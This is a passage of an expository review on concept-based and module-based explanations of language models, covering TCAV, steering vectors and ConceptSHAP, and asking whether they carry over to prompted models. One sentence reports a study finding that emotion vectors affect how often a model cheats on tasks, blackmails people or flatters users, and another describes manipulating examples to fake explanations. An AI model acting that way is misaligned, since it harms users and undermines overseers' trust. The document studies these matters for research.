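# Concept-based and module-based global explanations of language models, and whether they carry over from fine-tuned to prompted models

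## Fine-tuned models, prompted models and global explanations

A global explanation of a language model describes how the model, or one of its parts, behaves across many inputs. A local explanation describes why the model gave one particular output. Some global explanations use terms that readers can understand without technical training. A concept-based explanation names the human ideas, such as positive sentiment, on which a model's answers depend, and a module-based explanation describes what one part of the model does. Researchers developed most methods for producing these explanations by working with image classifiers and small language models. The models now in wide use are much larger and receive their tasks as written instructions, so findings from the small models may not hold for them.

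### One review, two models

Suppose the task is to label film reviews positive or negative, and the review reads, "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch."

One way to get a label is to train a model for the purpose. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced a language model that learns from unlabelled books and Wikipedia text by filling in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words). This first stage is pre-training, and it produces no verdicts on films. For those, a developer adds a classification layer. A special marker stands in front of every input, and after the last layer BERT holds a vector of 768 numbers at the marker's position. The new layer multiplies that vector by a small table of weights with one row per label, which for two labels means 1,536 new weights. Out come two scores, $z_+$ and $z_-$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

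$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

Training on labelled reviews then adjusts the new weights and all 110 million old ones until the right label tends to get the higher probability. Devlin and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models on 67,000 labelled examples from SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, and it reached 93.5% accuracy. A pre-trained model whose weights have been trained further on labelled examples of one task is called a fine-tuned model, and each new task needs its own fine-tuned copy.

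The other way is to put the task into the input text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that continues whatever text it receives. A user writes an instruction to judge the review, then the review, then the word "Answer", and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A model used this way, with its weights unchanged, is called a prompted model. The prompt may contain an instruction alone (zero-shot prompting) or several worked examples as well (few-shot prompting, typically with 10 to 100 examples for GPT-3). Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pre-training, but *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes that practitioners often use the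 term for apparent learning of new tasks.

A prompted model may continue the text with "positive", "a charming film", or something else. To get a definite label, researchers choose one word to stand for each label and compare only the probabilities of those words. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) scored their prompted models this way in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*.

### From the review to the score

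BERT and GPT-3 are both transformers and are built from the same parts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, and each successive layer adds to that vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and most methods for studying a model's internals work on activations.

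Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads in parallel. At the position of "joy", for example, a head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, transforms those tokens' vectors with a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the vector at "joy". In BERT, a head at any position can draw on the whole review, but in GPT-3 it can draw only on the current token and those before it. BERT's classification can therefore come from a marker at the start of the input, whereas in GPT-3 only the last position can draw on the whole prompt.

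The feed-forward block processes each position separately and is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from how well the incoming vector matches a pattern stored in its input weights, then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that number. The smaller BERT has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, nearly 37,000 in all.

After the last layer, GPT-3 multiplies the final vector by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Heads and feed-forward blocks add their outputs to the vector, so the logit of "positive" is a sum (ignoring normalisation steps), and a researcher can compute how much any one head contributed to it directly. This direct contribution excludes any effect the head may have through later layers that use its output.

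The two models now look more alike than they did. With softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so

$$\log\frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})} = z_+ - z_-$$

in both cases. In BERT the two scores come from the added layer, and in GPT-3 they are the logits of two chosen words.

### Concepts and modules

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a local explanation as an account of a single pair of prompt and output. For one review, it might be that the word "joy" raised the positive score. A global explanation might be that the score rises with praise for the acting across thousands of reviews, or that a certain attention head regularly carries information from "not" to the adjective after it. Such claims are global because of their scope, though they usually rest on many measurements of single cases.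 Unlike local claims, they can be true of the reviews tested but false of the rest.

In this literature, a concept is a property of text that a person can name. Researchers either look for it inside the model or vary it in the input. Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a concept vector. Concept activation vectors, for instance, are used to measure how much the output score changes when activations move in that direction. A module is a part of the model treated as a unit with a function: a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature or a group of these. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) defines a text module broadly, as any function from text to a single number. A neuron fits this definition once its values are averaged across tokens.

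An explanation of either kind is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, "this neuron detects praise" may fairly summarize the sentences that activate a neuron, even if the neuron's activity doesn't affect the label.

### The claim of 2023

The claim that these explanations were already used on prompted models comes from a survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023). In it, Zhao, Chen and colleagues divided the field by whether models are fine-tuned or prompted to do a task. They were pessimistic about carrying most older methods over to prompted models, because the methods would need too much computation and the models are too complex for simpler models to imitate. But they wrote that global techniques from the fine-tuning side, particularly concept-based and module-based explanation, were "widely employed"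 on prompted models too.

The survey cites no study for that sentence, but it later describes representation engineering, in which researchers find directions for concepts such as honesty in a large model's activations and add them back in to change what the model writes. The claim therefore had some support for concepts. Its support for modules looks weaker. The survey's examples of automatic descriptions come from BERT and from GPT-2 XL, a predecessor of GPT-3. It also acknowledges that most existing hypotheses about circuits (groups of connected parts that together carry out a function) were untested on large models, and it names one study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla as a recent attempt.

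More importantly, the same survey reports that there were no benchmark datasets for evaluating global explanations of a model's components, and no comprehensive comparison of explanations between fine-tuning and prompting. Its chapter on evaluation covers only local explanations of fine-tuned models and the reasoning that prompted models write out. If these techniques really were widely used on prompted models, there was no agreed test of whether they worked there.

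A later survey suggests that the 2023 imbalance was slow to disappear. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 24 methods, eight for each of three transformer designs. It classifies all eight methods for GPT-like models as local. The global methods are all for BERT-like models or models that combine the two designs. The table is only a selection, so it cannot show that nobody had produced global explanations of GPT-like models, but it would probably include some if they were common.

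### Three senses of transfer

The claim that an explanation method can be "employed on prompted models" can be true even if nearly everything one would want it to imply is false. At least three different things might transfer from fine-tuned to prompted models.

**Transfer of the method** means that the procedure can still be run on a prompted model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Usable XAI* how this can fail. A sentiment classifier outputs one number, and many explanation methods trace that number back to its sources. A model that writes freely can express approval in endlessly many sentences, so there is no single number to trace. They discuss local methods, but any global method that needs an output score has the same problem. For the film review, comparing the model's scores for two label words solves it, provided the researcher has access to any model internals the method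 requires. The problem remains for a prompt that asks for a paragraph on the film's merits.

**Transfer of the explanation** means that the same description of a concept or module stays true when the model is prompted. For example, a neuron might respond to praise when the model processes plain reviews. In a few-shot prompt, the word "positive" also appears as a label after several of the examples. If the neuron fires as strongly on those labels as on praise, "responds to praise" no longer describes it well, even though its weights are the same. The explanation then fails to transfer, although the method works in both settings.

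**Transfer of the evidence** means that tests passed on fine-tuned models are good grounds for trusting the method on prompted ones. Here the work of Singh and colleagues is a useful case. They tested Summarize and Score, their method for describing modules in words, on artificial modules with known answers and on parts of a pre-trained BERT. Neither test involved a prompted model. Success there may be a reason to try the method on one, but whether it is a reason to believe the resulting descriptions depends on how similar the two situations are, and that is exactly what is in doubt. (It is a step further still from the fine-tuned case, since this BERT had not been fine-tuned either.)

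### What else changes with the prompt

The categories of fine-tuned and prompted models also overlap. Zhao and colleagues distinguish base models, trained only to predict text, from assistant models, which developers train further to follow instructions and converse. LLaMA-2-Chat, for example, is an assistant model made from the base model LLaMA-2. The further training uses pairs of prompts and responses, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards answers that people prefer. An assistant model is therefore itself fine-tuned, though not for one task. Prompting it to label a review doesn't change its weights, but earlier training already has, and that training may well have included similar requests.

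How much this matters for explanations is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an assistant's knowledge comes mainly from pre-training. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which 1,000 selected instructions were enough to turn the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA into a capable assistant. If they are right, most concepts in a base model may persist in its assistant, but good answers after brief training don't show whether the concept vectors changed.

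A second complication affects any comparison between the two models of the film review. Devlin and colleagues' smaller BERT and the GPT-3 of Brown and colleagues differ in almost everything:

| | Fine-tuned BERT | Prompted GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 96 |
| Numbers in each activation | 768 | 12,288 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 96 |
| Text available at a position | Both sides | Current and earlier tokens |
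| Main pre-training task | Filling in hidden tokens | Predicting the next token |
| How the task arrives | Labelled examples that change the weights | Text in the prompt |
| Where the answer appears | Added classification layer | Logits of the next token |

BERT is an encoder, a transformer that builds representations of a complete text, and GPT-3 is a decoder, which generates text from left to right. If a sentiment vector worked well in BERT and badly in GPT-3, the cause might be prompting, size, architecture or pre-training, and we couldn't determine which from this comparison.

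This confusion has already misled people about behaviour. According to Mosbach and colleagues, most studies of how the two approaches cope with unfamiliar data had compared large prompted models, such as GPT-3, with much smaller fine-tuned ones, such as a 350-million-parameter relative of BERT. They repeated the comparison with seven models from one family, OPT, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave both approaches 16 examples. They also kept the label words in fine-tuning, so that both kinds of model answered in the same form. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with a second test set designed to catch models that rely on shared words. On that harder set, the large fine-tuned models did as well as the prompted ones or better. When the examples came from MNLI, one of the two training sets for this task, even the largest prompted model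 generalised well in only 4 of 10 runs. However, the headline results favour fine-tuning because they use the version of each fine-tuned model that did best on the harder test. When the versions were chosen by performance on familiar data instead, only the largest fine-tuned models generalised well.

This result matters for the 2023 survey, in which Zhao and colleagues took the differing performance of the two approaches on familiar and unfamiliar data as a sign that they rely on different reasoning. If much of the difference comes from unequal models, that inference has much less support. The reasoning could still differ, because two models can reach equal accuracy in different ways.

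A more recent experiment gives some reason to think that fine-tuned and prompted models do diverge. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, describe earlier comparisons as mixed and inconclusive, and attribute this to unequal set-ups. They taught 18 open models artificial languages with exact grammars, using the same strings for fine-tuning and prompting, and tested whether a model assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to slightly corrupted ones. Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on related languages. The probabilities they gave to individual strings agreed closely when both had only partly learned the language, but agreed less as they improved. So fine-tuning and prompting the same model with identical examples can lead to different preferences.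 But the experiment measured only outputs, on strings without meaning, so it does not show which concepts or modules the models used.

The corresponding experiment for explanations would involve fine-tuning a copy of a base model on film reviews, prompting the original with the same reviews and labels, and applying the same explanation method to both. The two models would then have the same size, architecture and pre-training. They would still differ in their weights and their inputs, since the prompted model would receive all the examples before the review to be classified. Ghosh and colleagues point out both differences for their own comparison.

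## Testing how much a prediction depends on a named concept

Comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one requires a method that works on both. For concepts, the usual starting point is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) developed for image classifiers. Given a concept and a class, TCAV measures the share of inputs for which a small push towards the concept would raise the class's score. For example, Kim and colleagues tested whether stripes matter when a network labels photographs as zebras. With film reviews, one could test whether praise matters to the label "positive".

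### From examples to a score

The researcher defines the concept with examples. For praise, the researcher collects a few dozen sentences that praise something and a set of random sentences for contrast. The sentences don't have to come from the model's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the model's labels. In one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept.

The researcher then runs all the sentences through the model, records their activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the praising sentences from the rest. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the praising side. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original implementation defaults to a support vector machine, while other versions use logistic regression or subtract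 the mean activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. All of these methods rest on the assumption that moving an activation along $v$ strengthens the concept, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) states.

If the classifier is accurate on new sentences, the layer's activations contain information about praise. The rest of the model may still ignore it. To find out, the researcher takes an input $x$ with activation $f(x)$ and asks how fast the class logit $h_k$ would change if the activation moved slightly along $v$:

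$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ shows how fast the logit rises with each number in the activation, and its dot product with $v$ is the sensitivity of the class to the concept. As *Detecting Concepts* explains, the sign of the sensitivity depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive.

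Even a random collection of sentences yields a vector, and therefore a score, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many different random sets, typically 500, and use a t-test to check whether the resulting scores differ from 0.5. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out that Kim and colleagues' published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts, a difference that matters for text.

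Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions written across them, some of the captions wrong, and used each network's accuracy on uncaptioned pictures to judge whether it relied on the object or the words. The TCAV scores followed that judgement closely. (With text, rewriting a sentence to change one concept offers a similar check.)

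### What counting signs hides

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the vector for praise is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and five positive reviews give these gradients:

| Review | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| B | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −0.6 |
| D | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 |
| E | (0, 0.3) | 0.24 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The mean sensitivity is 0.116. Reviews A and B count equally towards the score, although a push towards praise would affect A 25 times as strongly as B.

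There is a reason for counting signs. Sensitivities have no natural scale, as Schrouff and colleagues note, so an average of 0.116 at one layer isn't comparable with the same figure at another. But the count is fragile when sensitivities lie close to zero. A different sample of praising sentences would give a slightly different vector, and here a turn of about ten degrees in one direction makes B negative, while a similar turn in the other direction makes D positive:

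| Concept vector | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.44, 0.90) | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| (0.60, 0.80) | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| (0.72, 0.69) | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

The score doubles from top to bottom while the mean barely changes. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that collecting more examples doesn't necessarily fix this. The variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. But if a concept has almost no influence, its sensitivities are close to zero, and even tiny errors in the vector still flip their signs. The scores are therefore least reliable for borderline concepts, where researchers most need a reliable answer.

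Kim and colleagues' remedy is to average over many vectors, each from its own subset of the examples. With a fixed supply of examples, however, every additional vector leaves fewer for each, and all of them become noisier. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to fit one vector to all the examples and replace the count with a smooth function:

$$\text{score}_\alpha = \text{mean of } \Phi(\alpha\, S(x))$$

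Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. The last column of the table uses $\alpha = 5$. Under the original vector, Review B now contributes 0.58 instead of 1, and the score varies much less. Assuming Gaussian noise, Schnoor and colleagues derive one value of $\alpha$ that gives the same expected result as Kim and colleagues' averaging, with no more variance, and another that turns the result into a probability that the concept's influence is positive. Smoothing makes the score steadier, but it doesn't show whether $v$ represents praise or something that merely accompanied praise in the examples.

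### Concepts the model does not use

A gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change from the current activation. Suppose praise has raised a review's score from 0 to 6, and with it the output probability from 0.5 to 0.998. The probability curve is now so flat that its slope is about a hundredth of what it was at the start. The sensitivity is then close to zero even though praise caused the entire increase, a problem called gradient saturation. Using logits, as Kim and colleagues do, avoids the flattening at the output but not in the layers before it. Counting how many sensitivities are positive hides the problem, because a negligible positive value counts as much as a large one.

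Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV can also rate an irrelevant concept as significant. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where the bars were red or green at random. The network classified every test image correctly, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of its three layers. Scores for irrelevant concepts tended to be near 0 or 1, and were rarely near 0.5, which Kim and colleagues' paper treats as indicating no influence.

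Their remedy borrows from integrated gradients, a local method that adds up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The path runs from a baseline activation $a'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual activation $a$:

$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt$$

The result, integrated conceptual sensitivity, is easiest to understand when the baseline is the activation with some amount $\lambda$ of the concept removed, $a' = a - \lambda v$. The formula then reduces to $h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v)$, the drop in output when that amount of the concept is removed. In the bars experiment, this measure stayed close to zero for colour and was large for orientation. However, it requires choosing a baseline, and different baselines give different results.

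In the same work, Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants with no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those given global concept scores were right 65% of the time. Those who also received scores for each individual image were right 82% of the time. The task favoured local explanations because it involved single and often unusual images, but the global scores evidently did little to help people predict the network's labels.

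### Trials on text

The simplest demonstration on text is *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for Captum, a library of explanation tools. Its model is a convolutional network for IMDB film reviews, which combines neighbouring words through small sliding filters and is not a transformer. The tutorial compares the concept "positive adjectives" with five sets of random fragments of poetry. The concept scored consistently high for three positive sentences at both layers tested, and low for three negative sentences. Meta AI (2021) presented this as an indication that positive adjectives are important to the network's predictions of positive sentiment.

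The demonstration is weak evidence for that. With three sentences, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A bigger problem is that a classifier could separate the two sets of examples by punctuation alone, because each adjective is padded with full stops to fill seven positions, while the poetry is mostly words. The list of positive adjectives also includes "grotesque". The demonstration shows that TCAV runs on text, but the vector may have little to do with sentiment.

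Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, used TCAV to investigate why classifiers trained before the pandemic were poor at recognising anti-Asian racism connected with COVID-19. The researchers suspected that the classifiers had learned to recognise insults and profanity but not hostility expressed indirectly, as when a tweet renames the virus after Wuhan. They fine-tuned their classifiers from RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT. For each concept they collected 100 tweets, built 1,000 vectors from random groups of five tweets, and computed a score for each vector on 2,000 random tweets.

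| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit anti-Asian abuse | Accuracy (AUC) on mostly implicit abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| General Twitter abuse | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Tweets about East Asia in the pandemic | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The two older classifiers were insensitive to implicit abuse and also bad at detecting it, as one would expect if the sensitivity scores were right. Agreement across a handful of classifiers is weak evidence, but Nejadgholi and colleagues also used a variant of the score to choose training data. They picked the 3,000 least explicit tweets from the pandemic data and retrained the Wikipedia classifier with them. Its F1 score, which balances missed abuse against false alarms, rose from 0.27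 to 0.61. Adding the 4,000 tweets on which the classifier was least confident raised it only to 0.54, and adding all 16,000 gave 0.58. They chose both sample sizes by results on the same test set, which makes both methods look better than they are, but the explanation does seem to have identified what the classifier lacked.

Their method differed slightly from Kim and colleagues'. When they trained a linear classifier to find the concept vector, the choice of random tweets affected the scores so much that the results were not reproducible, so they instead averaged the activations of the concept examples, without a contrast set. This changes what a score means. In the original method, 0 means that the concept nearly always lowers the class score. In theirs, a random collection of tweets also scores 0.00, probably because the average includes whatever all tweets have in common, and more of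 that makes a tweet look less abusive. A score of 0 for the concept "COVID-19" therefore doesn't show whether the classifier ignores the topic or treats it as evidence against abuse. The random concept would also have been highly significant in a test against 0.5, so these results can be interpreted only by comparing them with the scores of random concepts.

The scores also depended heavily on which five tweets went into a vector. For one implicit concept, the pandemic-trained classifier's scores averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.42. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.46, so most of the vectors must have scored near 0 or near 1. This may be because only the classification head lies between these vectors and the logit. If the head were a single linear layer, as in BERT, the gradient would be the same for every input, and each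 vector would score exactly 0 or exactly 1.

Constructing the examples carefully can reduce such problems. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a public RoBERTa model that assigns several kinds of toxicity to online comments. They generated examples of sentiment, rather than collecting them, by inserting adjectives into the sentence "They are ___". They used 100 adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive. For the label "toxicity", very negative sentiment scored 0.87, negative sentiment 0.47, and the remaining levels 0. Since all the sentences had the same form, the form could not explain the difference.

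Nejadgholi and colleagues also checked the scores against the model's behaviour by appending the sentences to random tweets. Very negative sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, and positive ones had practically no effect. The two measures gave different results for a deliberately incoherent concept that mixed very negative with very positive adjectives. Its sentences raised the probability by 0.11, almost as much as ordinary negative ones did, but its TCAV score was 0.01. The researchers see this as an advantage, because TCAV responds only to coherent concepts. However, averaging would also produce a low score if opposite vectors cancelled. A low score may therefore mean that the examples were too varied, even if many of them strongly affect the model.

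The main finding was that replacing "They" with the name of a group made the model sensitive even to neutral statements about most of the groups tested. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the sensitivity stayed high when the adjective was very positive, so calling these groups wonderful could push a comment towards "toxic". For disabled people, the model lost its sensitivity to negative sentiment. Developers had trained this model specifically to reduce bias in its outputs. The result is specific enough to suggest what training data to add, although it comes from one sentence pattern.

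Because the examples define the concept, someone who controls them can control the explanation. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, slightly altered concept images to make corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs, or stripes unimportant for recognising zebras. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, but an attacker could still select misleading sentences. Even with honest examples, a TCAV score shows only that a concept is related to a prediction, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) observe in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. Several concepts may score well even though the most important one was never tested.

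### What changes when the task is in the prompt

Researchers can compute $S(x)$ for a prompted model as well as a fine-tuned one. The formula uses an activation, a vector and an output score, and all three are available from a prompted model after the researcher makes some choices that aren't needed with a classifier.

For the film review, the natural output is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", because the logit of "positive" alone could mislead. Suppose a push towards praise raises the logit of "positive" by 0.5 and that of "negative" by 0.8, perhaps because it makes any one-word verdict more likely. The logit of "positive" then has a positive sensitivity, even though the push has moved the model towards "negative". The difference changes by −0.3, which has the correct sign. The result still depends on the label words, and "good" and "bad" might give a different one.

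The researcher must also choose the token at which to read and push the activation. In a decoder such as GPT-3, the last token of the prompt is the closest equivalent of BERT's marker. The tokens of the review itself, where the praise occurs, are another option. Using a middle layer avoids the problems that each choice has late in the network. After the final attention block, activations at the review tokens cannot affect the answer, so every sensitivity there is exactly zero. Because the score counts only values above zero, it is then 0, the same as if praise always counted against a positive verdict. At the last token, the problem arises in the last layer. Apart from normalisation, the logit difference is a fixed weighted sum of the final activation, so the gradient is the same for every prompt and the score can only be 0 or 1.

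Large models also make the concept vector harder to estimate. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of concept examples per activation dimension from 30 to 0.1, the gap between their measure's results for relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank to a third of its size. A hundred examples amount to about 0.13 per dimension for BERT and 0.008 for GPT-3, which is far below the lowest ratio in that experiment. The experiment used images and the integrated measure, so it only suggests that a concept set of the size used for RoBERTa may be too small for larger models.

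The wording of the prompt affects the score in two ways. First, it changes the activations and gradients of the reviews under test, so the score describes the model and prompt together, and a different instruction might change it even if the weights stay the same. Second, it affects the concept vector, which depends on whether the researcher presents each praising sentence alone or inside the same instruction as the reviews. If only the praising examples carry the instruction, the vector will partly represent the instruction. It is probably safest to use one format for both the praising and comparison examples and to repeat the test with several wordings, as Kim and colleagues repeat it with several random sets. It is also unclear whether a vector learned from plain text keeps its meaning inside a prompt.

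Free text is the hardest case. If the prompt asks for a paragraph on the film, a researcher could write one favourable and one unfavourable paragraph in advance and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. Each probability is the product of the paragraph's token probabilities, so gradients still exist. But the result would cover only two of countless possible paragraphs, and the longer one would tend to get a lower probability. The researcher can instead give up the gradient, add a sizeable amount of $v$ to the activations, let the model write, and compare the text with what it writes without the addition.

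### Reading and adding concept vectors

That alternative has become a research programme in its own right. Representation engineering combines reading a concept, by measuring how far activations extend along its vector, with steering:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v$$

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) credits Zou and colleagues (2023) with finding broad concept directions that can be used for steering, and Tigges and colleagues (2023) with finding robust directions for sentiment. Steering is closely related to TCAV, which defines sensitivity by comparing $h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v)$ with $h_k(f(x))$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. Steering makes the same comparison with a large $\epsilon$. Steering needs no gradient or class score, so it suits models that generate free text.

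Some of this work takes its vectors directly from TCAV. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes prompting a model to produce toxic and non-toxic text, training a classifier on the activations at each layer, and taking the vector perpendicular to each classifier's boundary. It uses these vectors to steer the model, whereas Kim and colleagues used theirs to compute a score. Since the two kinds of text come from different prompts, each vector might represent an instruction to be toxic as much as toxicity itself. This ambiguity matters if the vectors are used to explain the model, though it may not matter for steering.

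A common alternative to the classifier is to subtract means. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a version that averages the final-token activations for each of two contrasting sets of inputs and takes the difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses only one prompt per concept. Its researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to "Tell me about" a word, recorded the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They took each vector from the version of the model they steered, base or assistant, so they did not have to assume that a concept has the same vector in both.

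The most extensive recent example is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the assistant model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, which made the model. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent, then averaged across stories and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text from the vectors, since these might have contaminated them.

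To check that the vectors tracked meaning rather than vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as news of a child's first steps. They read the activations at the token just before the assistant's reply and found that the expected vectors responded. In another test, they changed only a number in the prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller, and the vectors responded to how dangerous the dose was. This is a stricter check than the text versions of TCAV received, because a vector that had only picked up typical words or sentence forms would probably have failed it.

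They then measured whether the vectors influence what the model chooses. Because there was no class score to measure, they presented 64 activities in pairs labelled A and B, began the assistant's answer with an opening bracket, and compared the logits of "A" and "B" for the next token. Each pair appeared in both orders to guard against a general preference for one letter. From the 4,032 comparisons they computed an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Activities that activated the vector for "blissful" tended to have high ratings ($r = 0.71$), and those that activated the vector for "hostile" tended to have low ones ($r = -0.74$).

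Such correlations could arise even if the model did not use the vectors, so Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector at the tokens of half the activities and leaving the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity's chance of being preferred over an evenly matched one would rise to about 77% with "blissful" and fall to about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering closely matched the earlier correlations ($r = 0.85$). This pattern is more convincing than either single result because merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to raise and lower the ratings in the order the correlations predicted. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also affect how often the model cheats on tasks, blackmails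 people or flatters the user.

However, the researchers added large vectors, each half as long as a typical activation, in several layers at once. At that strength, adding "blissful" to the words "format data into tables" might change which activity the model takes the words to describe, not just how strongly the model prefers it. More importantly, steering shows that adding a concept can change the answer, but not that ordinary answers depend on the concept. For example, the model's output for a review with no praise can still be highly sensitive to added praise. Schrouff and colleagues' simplest formula tests dependence more directly by removing the amount of the concept already present and measuring how far the output falls.

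## Finding concepts in a model's activations, and building them into a model

With TCAV and steering, a researcher has to choose the concepts in advance and may never test the most important one. Other methods search the activations for concepts first, and the researcher names them afterwards. A researcher can also build a model that has to base its answer on named concepts. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls methods that explain a finished model "post-hoc" and models with concepts built in "explainable by design".

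### Concepts that are enough for the prediction

A list of influential concepts may leave out most of what a model uses. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore measure how much accuracy a model keeps when it has to predict from the concepts alone.

For film reviews, they take passages of ten consecutive words and compute the dot product of each passage's activation with each concept vector, setting low values to zero. A small network $g$ converts these concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the original model turns those into a label. If $A_f$ is the model's accuracy, $A_c$ the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores, and $A_r$ the accuracy of guessing, the completeness of the set of concepts is

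$$\eta = \frac{A_c - A_r}{A_f - A_r}$$

To find the concepts, Yeh and colleagues train the vectors and $g$ together to predict the labels, leaving the model unchanged. Two more terms in the objective pull each vector towards its nearest passages and push the vectors apart. A researcher then names each vector by reading its nearest passages and their most frequent words.

ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the concepts. Suppose praise for the acting alone has a completeness of 0.6, complaints about the plot alone 0.5, and the two together 0.9. Praise adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. Complaints get 0.4 by the same reasoning. With $m$ concepts in a set $C$, the average runs over every order in which they could be added:

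$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

This also gives credit to concepts that matter only in combination. For example, a model might answer "positive" when exactly one of two equally common, unrelated concepts is present. Predicting the answer from either concept alone is no better than guessing, but both together determine it, so each gets half the credit. TCAV measures only the effect of small pushes in one direction, so it could miss both.

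Yeh and colleagues first tested the search on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. People looking at the image patches nearest to each vector identified all five shapes with this method. With simpler methods they identified between 2.75 and 3.9 on average. For film reviews, where nobody knows the right answer, the researchers used a convolutional network with 90% accuracy and looked for four concepts. The set's completeness was 0.97, so the concept scores alone gave an accuracy of about 89%. As a check, the researchers added five passages typical of a concept to the end of every test review, which had an average positive score of 0.516 beforehand:

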